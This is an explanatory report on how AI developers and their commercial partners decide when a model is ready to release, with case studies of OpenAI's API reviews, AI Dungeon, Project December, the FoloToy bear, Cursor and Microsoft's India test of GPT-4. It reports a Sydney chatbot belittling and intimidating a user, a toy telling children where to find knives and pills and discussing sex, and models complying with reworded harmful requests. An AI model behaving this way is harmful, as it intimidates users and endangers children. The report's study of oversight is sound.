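# Who decides when a frontier AI model is ready: developers and the commercial partners that ship their models

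## How a model reaches users through another company's product

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, usually a large language model, that ranks among the most capable of its time. The developer, the company that trains the model, often supplies it to other firms as well as offering it under its own name. An integrator builds the model into a product it offers to users, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor has done with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A host is a cloud company that offers another company's model to its own customers, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude models and Microsoft does with OpenAI's. Microsoft is both a host and an integrator.

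The developer and its commercial partner each judge whether the model is ready for the public. A model is ready when its remaining risks are acceptable for a given release. A release decision is any decision to let people outside the two companies use the model, including in a limited test. The companies have different information and lose different amounts from a delay, so they can disagree in good faith. Outsiders learn of such disagreements largely from unnamed sources in the press, sworn testimony in one lawsuit, and the companies' own statements.

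### From training to a user's screen

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numerical values that determine its output. The developer saves versions along the way, called checkpoints. Checkpoints of the same model can behave differently, and a partner may hold an earlier one than the developer later releases, so a test result applies only to the checkpoint tested. During training, only the developer can see a problem, fix it or stop the work, and flaws from this period tend to last. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) divide the path to the user into data, model, distribution and application, and argue that controls at deployment can rarely fix what went wrong in the model. They synthesize earlier literature and report no new measurements.

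The developer then tests a candidate checkpoint by measuring its dangerous capabilities and having red teams attack it to find failures. The developer usually addresses these failures with further training, which produces a model-level safeguard, such as a learned refusal, and a new checkpoint that also needs testing. At this stage, the developer can still withhold the model without affecting anyone's existing customers. The tests have limits, however. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, warns that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once an attacker rewords them.

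An integrator sees only the test results that the developer shares, and public documents do not supply the rest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers on what they disclose and found that the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable. The more relevant finding for an integrator is that developers tend to publish evaluation results but give limited information about the methods behind them.

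The developer next gives a partner access to the model. It either delivers the weights or keeps them on its own servers and lets the partner send requests through an API (application programming interface), which connects one company's software to another's. The partner can now find failures for itself and can refuse to build on the model. It usually cannot repair the model, although some developers permit fine-tuning, which is further training on the partner's own data. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken the developer's safeguards. The partner may know too little about the underlying model to notice, and the developer cannot foresee every modification.

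The integrator then builds the product. It writes standing instructions that accompany each user's message, connects the model to data and other software, and adds filters on inputs and outputs. Many problems first appear at this stage. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a firm at the end of the chain may not know of a risk: suppliers withhold what they know, probably for commercial confidentiality; a supplier may not know that it has created the risk; or the risk arises only when separately built parts interact. The integrator is best placed to find and fix faults of interaction, which the developer may not see unless it inspects the finished application. Either firm can stop the release at this point. The integrator can decline to launch, and the developer can refuse access or, where the contract requires its approval, withhold that approval.

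A limited test is already a release, since outsiders use the product, but either company can still end it with little disruption. Users' complaints reach the integrator first, while whichever company runs the servers holds the logs of what users typed. The integrator can tighten an instruction or a filter within hours, but the developer has to fix flaws in the model itself through more training. If the integrator does not report such a flaw, the developer may keep supplying the same model to other firms.

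After general launch, largely the same companies can stop a model from reaching users, but doing so now takes a working service away from people who rely on it. The integrator can withdraw or restrict its product, a host can suspend a customer, and a developer with an API can cut off the supply.

### A ready model and a ready product

NIST's draft states that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone", because they also depend on the integrator's safeguards and how it chooses to use the model. The same is true of accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice when a customer asks about cancelling a booking. Suppose the developer has tested the model well and has good grounds to call it ready for general use. The agency tells the chatbot to settle disputes without staff but forgets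 to supply the current booking terms, so the chatbot invents some. The agency has misjudged its product even though the developer was right about the model.

In a different hypothetical case, the model gives out instructions for a chemical weapon whenever a user rewords the request, and the developer has wrongly declared it ready for anyone to use. The agency's product accepts only a booking number and a menu choice, so no customer can type such a request. The agency can therefore be right that its product is ready even though the developer is wrong about the model.

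Approval of the model therefore cannot replace approval of the product, or vice versa. If a product is safe because users can only choose from a menu, the developer learns little from it about the thousands of other products that may use the same model. The agency's judgement no longer applies once it replaces the menu with an open text box, even if the model's weights have not changed.

### Weights, licences and API access

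Whoever runs the servers can observe the model in use and turn it off. The developer runs them when an integrator calls the developer's API, and the partner runs them when the developer has delivered the weights.

When another company hosts a model, the developer can lose sight of how customers use it. According to *Data protection*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, Amazon copies a delivered model into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor customers' prompts and outputs. Microsoft describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud. The models have no contact with OpenAI's own services, Microsoft's filters check prompts and outputs, and authorised Microsoft employees may examine samples that its abuse monitoring has flagged. Microsoft can also limit a customer's access if their use points to severe or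 repeated abuse. However, an answer on Microsoft Learn's question-and-answer pages, which is weaker evidence than product documentation, describes Claude models in Microsoft's catalogue as running on outside infrastructure that Anthropic manages.

A developer without access to the servers can still set conditions. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers make human review a condition of supplying certain models, including Claude Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2. Amazon keeps customers' prompts and the model's outputs for up to 30 days and may review them. Customers who have forbidden retention get an error instead of an answer unless they qualify for an exemption. Anthropic never receives the text, so it depends on Amazon to find the misuse that the review is meant to catch.

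A licence gives a firm legal permission to run a model, but the firm also needs the model's files. Once it has them, it can run the model whatever its contract says, and the developer must rely on the firm to comply or go to court. Publishing the weights removes even that remedy in practice. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* that a developer that publishes its weights, or loses them in a leak, cannot decommission the systems that others build with them.

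API access mostly gives a developer the stronger position, because it can withhold new models immediately, but a partner may keep using existing ones for weeks after the developer decides to end the contract. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, announced that the company would end Cursor's contract and proposed a shutoff on 12 November, which it described as the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service; it did not claim that Cursor was unsafe. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that OpenAI also chose to withhold future models from Cursor in the meantime.

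Cursor did not depend heavily on OpenAI's models. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying they accounted for about 5% of user traffic. The same article, citing another outlet, reported that Cursor's users could still reach OpenAI's models with their own API keys or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. If that is correct, a developer that cuts off an integrator does not necessarily cut off the integrator's users.

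### The tools each side holds

Control over access is the developer's most direct tool, since an integrator cannot ship a model it cannot run. Contracts set out permitted uses, notice periods and rights to later checkpoints. OpenAI says it typically writes custom contracts for large partners, partly so that the integration "provides for safety at scale". In a pre-launch review, the developer examines an integrator's application and must approve it before it goes live. In a joint review, people from both companies consider whether a model is ready, as in the Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI, which reviews certain models before release. Product-level safeguards, such as filters, instructions and limits on conversation length, let an integrator reduce a risk without waiting for a new checkpoint. A staged release opens the model to successively larger groups, with a check before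 each step. Statutes also impose different duties on developers and integrators.

Under the profile by Barrett and colleagues, voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, an organisation should take on a risk assessment or risk management task if it has the information and ability to act on it usefully, could develop that ability, or is much better placed than others in the chain. The developer therefore tests for dangerous capabilities, because such tests need direct access to the model or its training data. It also tries to foresee misuse, guards against it and gives integrators the information they need. The integrator works out the risks of its particular use, asks for missing information and reports serious faults and near misses to the developer. An integrator that substantially fine-tunes a model should consider taking on some of the developer's testing.

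Other work also supports giving developers a large share of the responsibility. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on the European Union's AI Act, argues that for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), limits on reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content work more reliably inside the model than as overlapping safeguards in every product. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated developers of general-purpose AI as most responsible for addressing risks, with governments and standards bodies also near the top. The survey covered responsibility in general, not who should decide on a release.

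The Berkeley principle leaves that question open too. If two firms both have enough information to act, both have a duty to assess the risk. Barrett and colleagues want organisations to check their main risk-management steps before each go/no-go decision, but two firms can both check carefully and reach opposite decisions.

### A week's delay in numbers

An invented example shows how this can happen even when neither firm has made a mistake. A developer and an integrator are about to launch a product and consider waiting a week for more safety work. The delay would cost the integrator $10m in lost business and the developer $2m. It would also cut the two firms' expected costs from harm, such as compensation and lost reputation, by $8m. The integrator bears 20% of those costs and the developer 80%.

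| Whose costs count | Cost of waiting | Harm costs avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | $10m | $1.6m | Ship |
| Developer | $2m | $6.4m | Wait |
| Both firms | $12m | $8m | Ship |
| Both firms and third parties | $12m | $18m | Wait |

The last row adds $10m of harm to people outside the two companies, which the delay would prevent and neither firm pays for. When that harm is included, waiting is better overall.

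The developer already prefers to wait, but giving it a veto protects third parties only if it declines to sell that veto. The developer gains $4.4m from waiting, while the integrator gains $8.4m from shipping. If the integrator pays the developer any amount between those two sums, perhaps through a higher access fee, both firms are better off shipping.

Making the integrator bear the whole $8m does not help either. The integrator still ships, because it gains $10m by doing so, and the developer now wants to ship too, because waiting would lose it $2m and save it nothing. Counting harm to third parties changes the result. If the integrator must pay for that $10m of harm on top of its original $1.6m, its costs from shipping come to $11.6m, which exceeds its $10m gain, so it waits. If the firms instead share the full $18m in the old proportions, the integrator's part is only $3.6m and it still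 wants to ship. But shipping would gain it $6.4m and cost the developer $12.4m, so it can no longer afford to buy the developer's consent. The outcome then depends on whether the developer has the power to hold the model back.

Formal models of the AI supply chain show related effects, though they cover how much firms invest in safety rather than when they launch. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that a weak safety requirement that applies only to integrators can lower safety, because the developer cuts its own effort and relies on them to make up the difference. The effect does not appear in Tsoy's model, which adds competition between integrators and bargaining over access fees. He does find that the developer may spend too little on safety, because the fees do not fully repay it for the benefit of that spending. He assumes in his main model that integrators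 alone bear the cost of accidents, the reverse of the 80% share above, and he leaves out catastrophic risks.

The invented figures also rest on the assumption that both firms accept the same estimate of the harm. Real firms would argue about it, since each sees a different part of the evidence, but even if they agreed, they could still disagree about whether to wait. With a 20% share, the integrator waits only if it expects the delay to save the two firms more than $50m, while the developer waits if it expects a saving of more than $2.5m. If both expect a saving between those amounts, the developer wants to wait and the integrator does not.

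## OpenAI's control over small companies building on its models, 2020 to 2026

A developer that can cut off an integrator's only model can block a product without persuading the integrator that it is unready. OpenAI gained this power in June 2020, when it opened an API to its GPT-3 models in a private beta. GPT-3 was a large language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI kept the weights and sold access, so it could restrict or end any customer's use. OpenAI's documents call these customers "developers", but in the supply chain they were integrators. Some were individuals working alone.

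### Approval before launch

When OpenAI announced the API, it described a "mandatory production review process" for applications before launch. Integrators with access could experiment with the models before applying. Reviewers considered who would use the application, how risky it was, how the applicant planned to deal with misuse and how open-ended it was. A product that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt was easy to abuse. An integrator could reduce that risk by restricting the topics, filtering the output or having a person check it.

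According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a programming guide to GPT-3, OpenAI counted an application as live once more than five people received the model's output, even if they all worked for the integrator. A private test with six people therefore needed OpenAI's approval. An integrator that went live without approval could lose its access key without warning and have its account permanently blocked.

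Applicants filled in a form, the Pre-Launch Review Request, which OpenAI has since retired. They described the product in no more than five lines and supplied a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. They also stated how much text a user could enter and the model could return, and listed protections such as rate limits, filters and human checks. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information. Applicants did not have to share every prompt, so the reviewers relied heavily on the applicant's account of the product.

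Some of OpenAI's limits were very specific. Under a rule quoted in *Confused with the use case guideline*, a question on its developer forum, OpenAI "sometimes" approved tools for summarising text if they accepted at most a paragraph, or 150 tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text), and used OpenAI's content filter. In February 2021 the company clarified that it would not permit tools that generated tweets or Instagram posts, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026).

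The rules for chatbots were harder to interpret. The guidelines quoted in *Safety guidance*, another forum thread, ruled out flirtatious, romantic and sexual chatbots. A general friendship bot had to meet a very high bar, for instance by reliably keeping to a few topics. An OpenAI employee in the same thread called open-ended chatbots "a disallowed use case", but an integrator replied by quoting the documentation, which did not rule them out entirely. The answer in *Is it allowed if I use the API* was an unqualified no, because users might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or take medical or legal advice from it.

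OpenAI could also change its rules while an integrator was still building. One integrator complained in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* that OpenAI had stopped allowing its application halfway through development. It argued that a game character could hardly mislead anyone about the real world, and suspected that the ban on flirtation protected OpenAI's reputation more than it protected users. The reply listed risks such as false medical information and encouragement of self-harm. Another participant gave a better argument for caution, reporting that a test chatbot without content filters had repeatedly told its makers that racist words were not racist.

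### AI Dungeon, 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which players type whatever they want to do and a language model continues the story. Its maker, Latitude, relied on OpenAI as its only supplier of language models. In early 2021, Latitude learned that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children.

Latitude gives its account in *OpenAI and Filters*, an AI Dungeon help page written after the event. It says that it raised the matter with OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to prohibit such material. Latitude says it agreed with the prohibition but objected to having to either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. "The risk of getting shut down was real," Latitude wrote. OpenAI's published changelog has no entry between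 12 March and 4 August 2021, so OpenAI may have told Latitude about the new rule privately.

OpenAI said much less in public. In a May 2021 article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Wired mentioned a recent warning from OpenAI and reported that Latitude had already banned players over such content. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Wired that "content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one". The two companies therefore agreed that the game was not acceptable as it stood, but disagreed about how much else a filter could block and how long Latitude could take to build one.

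Latitude chose to build its own filter and released it as a test on 26 April 2021. In an announcement the next day, quoted by ActuIA, Latitude said the filter targeted sexual content that might involve minors. Utah Business reports that some players feared the restrictions would keep expanding. The filter mistakenly blocked a player who typed a sentence about an "8-year-old laptop", and an automated system wrongly banned other players. Latitude says it had to have people read players' stories to comply with OpenAI's requirements. Many players regarded this as an invasion of privacy.

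The game sometimes produced the offending text itself. Some players found unsafe material in Latitude's fine-tuning data. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but says it then found that OpenAI's base model "also contained unsafe data". The game went on producing forbidden content, and some players lost their accounts over text they had not written. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) does not mention AI Dungeon, but it lends this account some support. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that it first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and filtered toxic training data less aggressively than it might have. If Latitude is right, OpenAI was holding it to a rule that OpenAI's own model broke, and Latitude could not retrain that model.

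OpenAI and Latitude reached a compromise in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes Latitude's announcement that requests caught by OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models instead of being blocked. Players could continue under Latitude's narrower content policy, and Latitude ended manual moderation that month. OpenAI controlled what its own models wrote but gave up some influence over the game, because Latitude now had another model to use. Latitude later changed its main supplier and stopped depending on a single one.

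### Project December, 2021

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, released a chatbot service called Project December in early September 2020. He called it his "vacation project" in *Project December is out now* (2020), a post on his forum. Rohrer had built the service with a borrowed beta-testing credential, which let him release it to the public even though OpenAI had not admitted him to the beta.

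Rohrer designed the base chatbot, Samantha, to be warm and curious. Users could also create their own chatbots, and one man made an imitation of his dead fiancée. According to Futurism, when OpenAI learned of the project, it told Rohrer to either dilute it to prevent possible misuse or shut it down. Rohrer refused the conditions. NDTV reports that on 1 September 2021 he published a screenshot of an email from OpenAI, which he called "Samantha's death sentence", and wrote that he had never dealt with "such a group of unimaginative, uncurious people".

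OpenAI's general guidelines explain its position better than the press coverage does. Project December offered open-ended companionship, which OpenAI approved rarely if at all, and a bereaved man talking to a chatbot imitating his dead fiancée is an obvious example of the attachment that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. The press accounts do not show that the chatbot harmed him or anyone else. An opinion piece in The Next Web (2021) defended OpenAI, calling the chatbot "yet another silly little snake oil project" and arguing that people were exaggerating what GPT-3 could do. Such exaggeration is a reason for a company not to associate itself with a product, but it is little evidence that the product was dangerous.

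OpenAI later allowed some products of this kind. Under a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), an application could simulate another person if that person explicitly consented or if the integrator clearly labelled the result as "simulated" or "parody". A clearly labelled imitation of a dead woman would have met the second condition, but it would still have had to follow OpenAI's other rules.

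### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI relaxed its controls on API access before it relaxed its review of apps. In November 2021 it ended the API waiting list but still reviewed apps before they went live. It also banned adult content then, explaining that its system could not reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable uses (OpenAI, 2021), a problem Latitude's players had already encountered.

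OpenAI ended the review in the autumn of 2022. According to its changelog, from 25 October integrators still had to submit their applications but could release them without waiting for approval, if they complied with OpenAI's policies. From 9 November they no longer had to register applications at all, so OpenAI gave up its list of what they were building.

Many people learned only in March 2023, when OpenAI announced the ChatGPT API, that the company had stopped reviewing apps before launch. The announcement, now titled *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, lists "Removing our pre-launch review (unlocked by improving our automated monitoring)" among the changes of the previous six months. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reported the removal as still to come. It also quoted OpenAI's other justification, that "the overwhelming majority of apps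 were approved during the vetting process".

A high approval rate is weak evidence that the review was unnecessary. Most applications may have been harmless, but integrators also knew the rules in advance, and some will have added filters or dropped an idea before applying, which the approval rate does not show. To judge the review's value, OpenAI would need to know what integrators would have launched without it.

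The lessons OpenAI published in March 2022 provide a better argument for monitoring. The company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not foreseen or not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had limited the length of outputs because it feared long disinformation texts, but a pilot study found that these limits had little effect on violations. A reviewer with a short video would have struggled to predict any of this. At the time, however, OpenAI presented the review as one of several overlapping protections and did not suggest that monitoring could replace it.

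After the change, OpenAI relied on its contracts and on monitoring how customers used the models. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) incorporate the usage policies, so an integrator that breaks those policies also breaks its contract. When OpenAI ended registration, it promised automated and manual checks, which it expected to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers", according to a notice quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. If the checks reveal a violation, OpenAI can suspend the integrator.

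This arrangement catches some problems that a review cannot, including those caused by changes an integrator makes after launch, but users encounter them before OpenAI does. OpenAI may also know less about the setting than it did when its form required applicants to say who their users were. An explanation of how to strike a match is harmless in a camping guide and dangerous in a toy, and the text that passes through the API may not reveal which product it came from. OpenAI also has to find unacceptable products itself, whereas applicants once had to satisfy it that their products were acceptable.

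OpenAI has since brought prior approval back for a few kinds of customer. Under the policies that take effect on 20 November 2026, customers need its approval for uses in national security, intelligence and law enforcement, and for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. Running an application on an OpenAI model does not by itself trigger the direct-access requirement, so most integrators can still launch without asking.

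### FoloToy, 2025

In November 2025, the consumer group PIRG published its tests of four toys that contain chatbots. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) warned that AI toys can have disturbing conversations with children. The most prominent example was Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the bear told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It also explained how to light a match and discussed sexual subjects in detail. Some conversations lasted up to an hour, and PIRG noted that safeguards can fail over that length of time.

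PIRG's report came out on 13 November, and by the next day OpenAI had told the group that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), published on 20 November, places the suspension a few days later, but PIRG's own dated statement is better evidence. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling all its products and began what it called a company-wide safety audit. Unlike a halt to sales, suspending API access can also affect bears already sold, because they need a connection to the model to hold a conversation.

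In Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI says that its rules on minors apply to every API customer and that "we monitor and enforce them". But OpenAI suspended the toy's maker after an outside group tested the toy, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had already flagged it.

The review that OpenAI abolished in 2022 might have caught the problem. FoloToy would have had to state that its users were children, and an open-ended companion would have faced the strictest standard in the guidelines. OpenAI's forum staff had advised an integrator worried about young users to limit a chatbot's output with content and toxicity filters. But the review could also have missed the problem, because FoloToy would have chosen the inputs for its own two-minute video, which would not have shown how the bear behaved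 after an hour.

Kumma returned to FoloToy's online shop a week after the company halted sales, Fox News reports. FoloToy said it had strengthened its filters and other safeguards. It is uncertain which model the bear then used. KnowTechie's *OpenAI lets the problematic AI teddy bear back in* says it ran on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. But *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, says the evidence was that another outlet had seen GPT-5.1 among the options in Kumma's online portal, and that neither company had confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. The list of options may have been out of date, or OpenAI may have reinstated FoloToy without announcing it. Either way, the public could not tell whether OpenAI had examined the repaired product before it went back on sale.

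R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, called the removal of one product "a good step but far from a systemic fix". A toymaker that OpenAI cuts off can still buy access to another company's models.

### Cursor, 2026

OpenAI can also withdraw access from a company whose product it has not called unsafe. On 28 August 2026, it decided to end its contract with Cursor over the coding tool's new owner, SpaceX. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in stock, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* dates the completion to 14 August. Cursor was by then far larger than Latitude or FoloToy.

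OpenAI based its decision on what other Musk companies had done. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel only for a limited time after a change of control, so it would have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved. OpenAI also mentioned "a new level of accountability" for the use of its forthcoming model, Astra.

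The decision also suited OpenAI commercially. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted Cursor in order to compete with coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the withdrawal turned access to models into a "competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. This is an analyst's reading of the effect and does not establish OpenAI's motive.

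OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to train rival models. It says a rival trained this way can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards, but the rule also protects OpenAI's business. Cursor and SpaceX had already trained a model together, and The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) says they released it in July as Grok 4.5. OpenAI could therefore have had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to distrust SpaceX as Cursor's new owner, and OpenAI's post does not show how much each counted.

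Engadget reports that Cursor could choose an earlier end date than the one OpenAI proposed. Cursor's right to notice came from its contract, and the law may offer little further protection. The Next Web points out that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who decide to leave a supplier, but not customers the supplier drops.

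## The joint safety board and Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, 2022

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy or drop Cursor without endangering its own work, but it couldn't do the same with Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied the computing power for training its models. The two companies reviewed certain models jointly through their Deployment Safety Board (DSB). In 2022, Microsoft gave some Bing users in India a chatbot that ran on an unreleased version of GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft did so without the DSB's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test involved GPT-4 but later confirmed that it did.

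### How the board reviews a model

Most public knowledge of the board's design comes from a single paper on safety policies that Microsoft (2023) prepared for the UK AI Safety Summit. According to the paper, the companies set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any law or outside commitment required such a review.

Microsoft and OpenAI jointly define capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one must go to the board for review before its first release or before its use in a product. The paper does not give the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how capable a model must be to trigger a review. A model that crosses one may still be released, but only after the two companies examine it together, partly to find out what it can do.

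Staff prepare written evidence, which Microsoft calls artefacts, for the board. These documents record how the companies identified, measured and tried to reduce the model's risks. They can cover red teaming and evaluations by third parties, though Microsoft says only that it uses these "as appropriate". Staff rely on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building AI systems, and on OpenAI's experience of developing and deploying models.

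Under this description, a trial with a few thousand people would need a review just as a worldwide launch would, if the model had crossed a capability threshold and nobody outside the companies had used it before. But Microsoft wrote the description about a year after the India test and said it was still refining the process, so the rules in 2022 may have treated small trials differently.

Microsoft then reviews the product on its own, testing the model as users will encounter it, with filters and other product-level safeguards in place, to check whether those safeguards work. Microsoft's example is Bing Chat, the public version of the chatbot. Microsoft and OpenAI staff first attacked the model together. Microsoft's testers then attacked the finished application, while others used it as ordinary customers would, to find failures that occur in normal use. Microsoft also built partly automated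 measurements of harmful and invented content, which it repeats whenever the product changes. OpenAI has no stated role in this second review.

Difficult cases can go to Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, which brings together senior leaders and staff from research, engineering and policy. In 2023 Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, chaired the council. OpenAI had a formal say only through the joint board, so a product team could pass every internal check at Microsoft without anyone at OpenAI agreeing that the model was ready.

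### What the companies have not made public

Microsoft's paper does not list the board's members or the number each company appoints. It also does not include a voting rule, a procedure for a tie or a penalty for going ahead without approval.

Without those rules, it is impossible to tell whether either company has a veto. Suppose each company has the same number of votes. If a tie blocks the release, either company can stop the other. If a tie leaves each company free to do what its contracts allow, the board only advises, and Microsoft can release a model it already has on its servers.

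Even a clear veto would have needed a way to enforce it. OpenAI might have withheld later models from Microsoft or gone to court, if its contracts allowed that. Either step would have damaged its relationship with the company that provided its computing power. Microsoft was in a stronger position because it could refuse to ship an OpenAI model simply by leaving it out of Bing.

It is unclear whether the board still operates. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) has a chapter on how the company decides to release AI systems and models, with parts on deployment safety and on a programme for sensitive uses and emerging technologies. None of the chapter's headings mention the joint board, but that is weak evidence that the companies have abolished it. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati,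 OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in court about a dispute among the company's leaders over whether a new model could bypass a safety board. Murati has since left OpenAI, so her testimony doesn't show whether the board still operates.

### What users saw

On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. According to the post, which Mollman (2023) recounts in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, the chatbot became rude after the user compared it with a robot named Sofia. When the user threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." When the user then suggested sharing screenshots, the chatbot called this the act of someone "either delusional or paranoid".

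Another user wrote that the bot needed to be "removed or fixed completely", according to Semafor. The customer service representative who answered on the forum did not seem to know about the test and asked whether the complaint was about Bing at all.

Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on them. But the user's post appeared on Microsoft's forum almost three months before journalists published similar conversations with the new Bing, so the user could not have been imitating those. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, first suspected a hoax but later concluded it was not one.

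The complaints attracted little attention until February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, pointed them out. Schmidt thought Microsoft had also tested Sydney in Indonesia. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* concluded that the chatbot's problems were already evident in November.

The executive in charge, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, had apparently not seen them. He wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. None of these accounts includes the number of people who took part in the trial or how many had conversations like the one in the forum post.

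### Which model was behind Sydney

Sydney was the code name of a chat feature, and Microsoft could replace the model behind it without changing the name, so the forum post does not prove that its author was talking to GPT-4. The replies may have come from an older model that Microsoft had been testing for some time, or Microsoft may have been running more than one model at once.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the complaints were connected with GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the safety board learned of the India tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, which fits the forum posts. The November replies also resemble those of the public preview that Microsoft opened in February 2023. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023), Microsoft announced in March that this preview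 had run on an early version of GPT-4 from the start.

The resemblance is the weaker reason to think GPT-4 wrote the reply about being "irrelevant and doomed", because different models could have produced a similar personality if Microsoft gave Sydney similar instructions or examples throughout the tests. It is well established that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, but less certain that GPT-4 wrote that reply.

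A model that Microsoft tested in 2022 was probably an earlier checkpoint than the one in the February 2023 preview, and OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until that March. Microsoft says that the joint board reviewed GPT-4, but its paper does not give the date of the review or the checkpoint. The board could have approved a later version before the public preview without ever approving the one that people in India used.

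### The missing approval

In a 2024 New York Times report, Kokotajlo said some OpenAI employees believed that the version of Bing tested in India contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Others had told him that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests. He cited the episode as an example of how OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

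Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, and he had left OpenAI as a critic of its approach to safety. Rosie Campbell, another former employee, gave similar evidence in court in 2026. A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published that April, also found that Microsoft had bypassed the board. The reporters conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal documents, so their evidence probably went beyond what the two former employees knew. Still, all three accounts may be partly based on the same conversations inside OpenAI.

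The New Yorker report added that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If so, the two companies openly disagreed about a release, and Microsoft won because it controlled the product and could run the model. In Kokotajlo's version, Microsoft may simply have failed to ask, and OpenAI never had a chance to object.

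The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because OpenAI could not have advised against a test it had not heard of. Both could be true if some people at OpenAI knew of Microsoft's plan and opposed it, while the safety board's members learned only later that Microsoft had carried it out. In that case, an objection from one part of OpenAI would never have reached the board, which was supposed to settle such questions.

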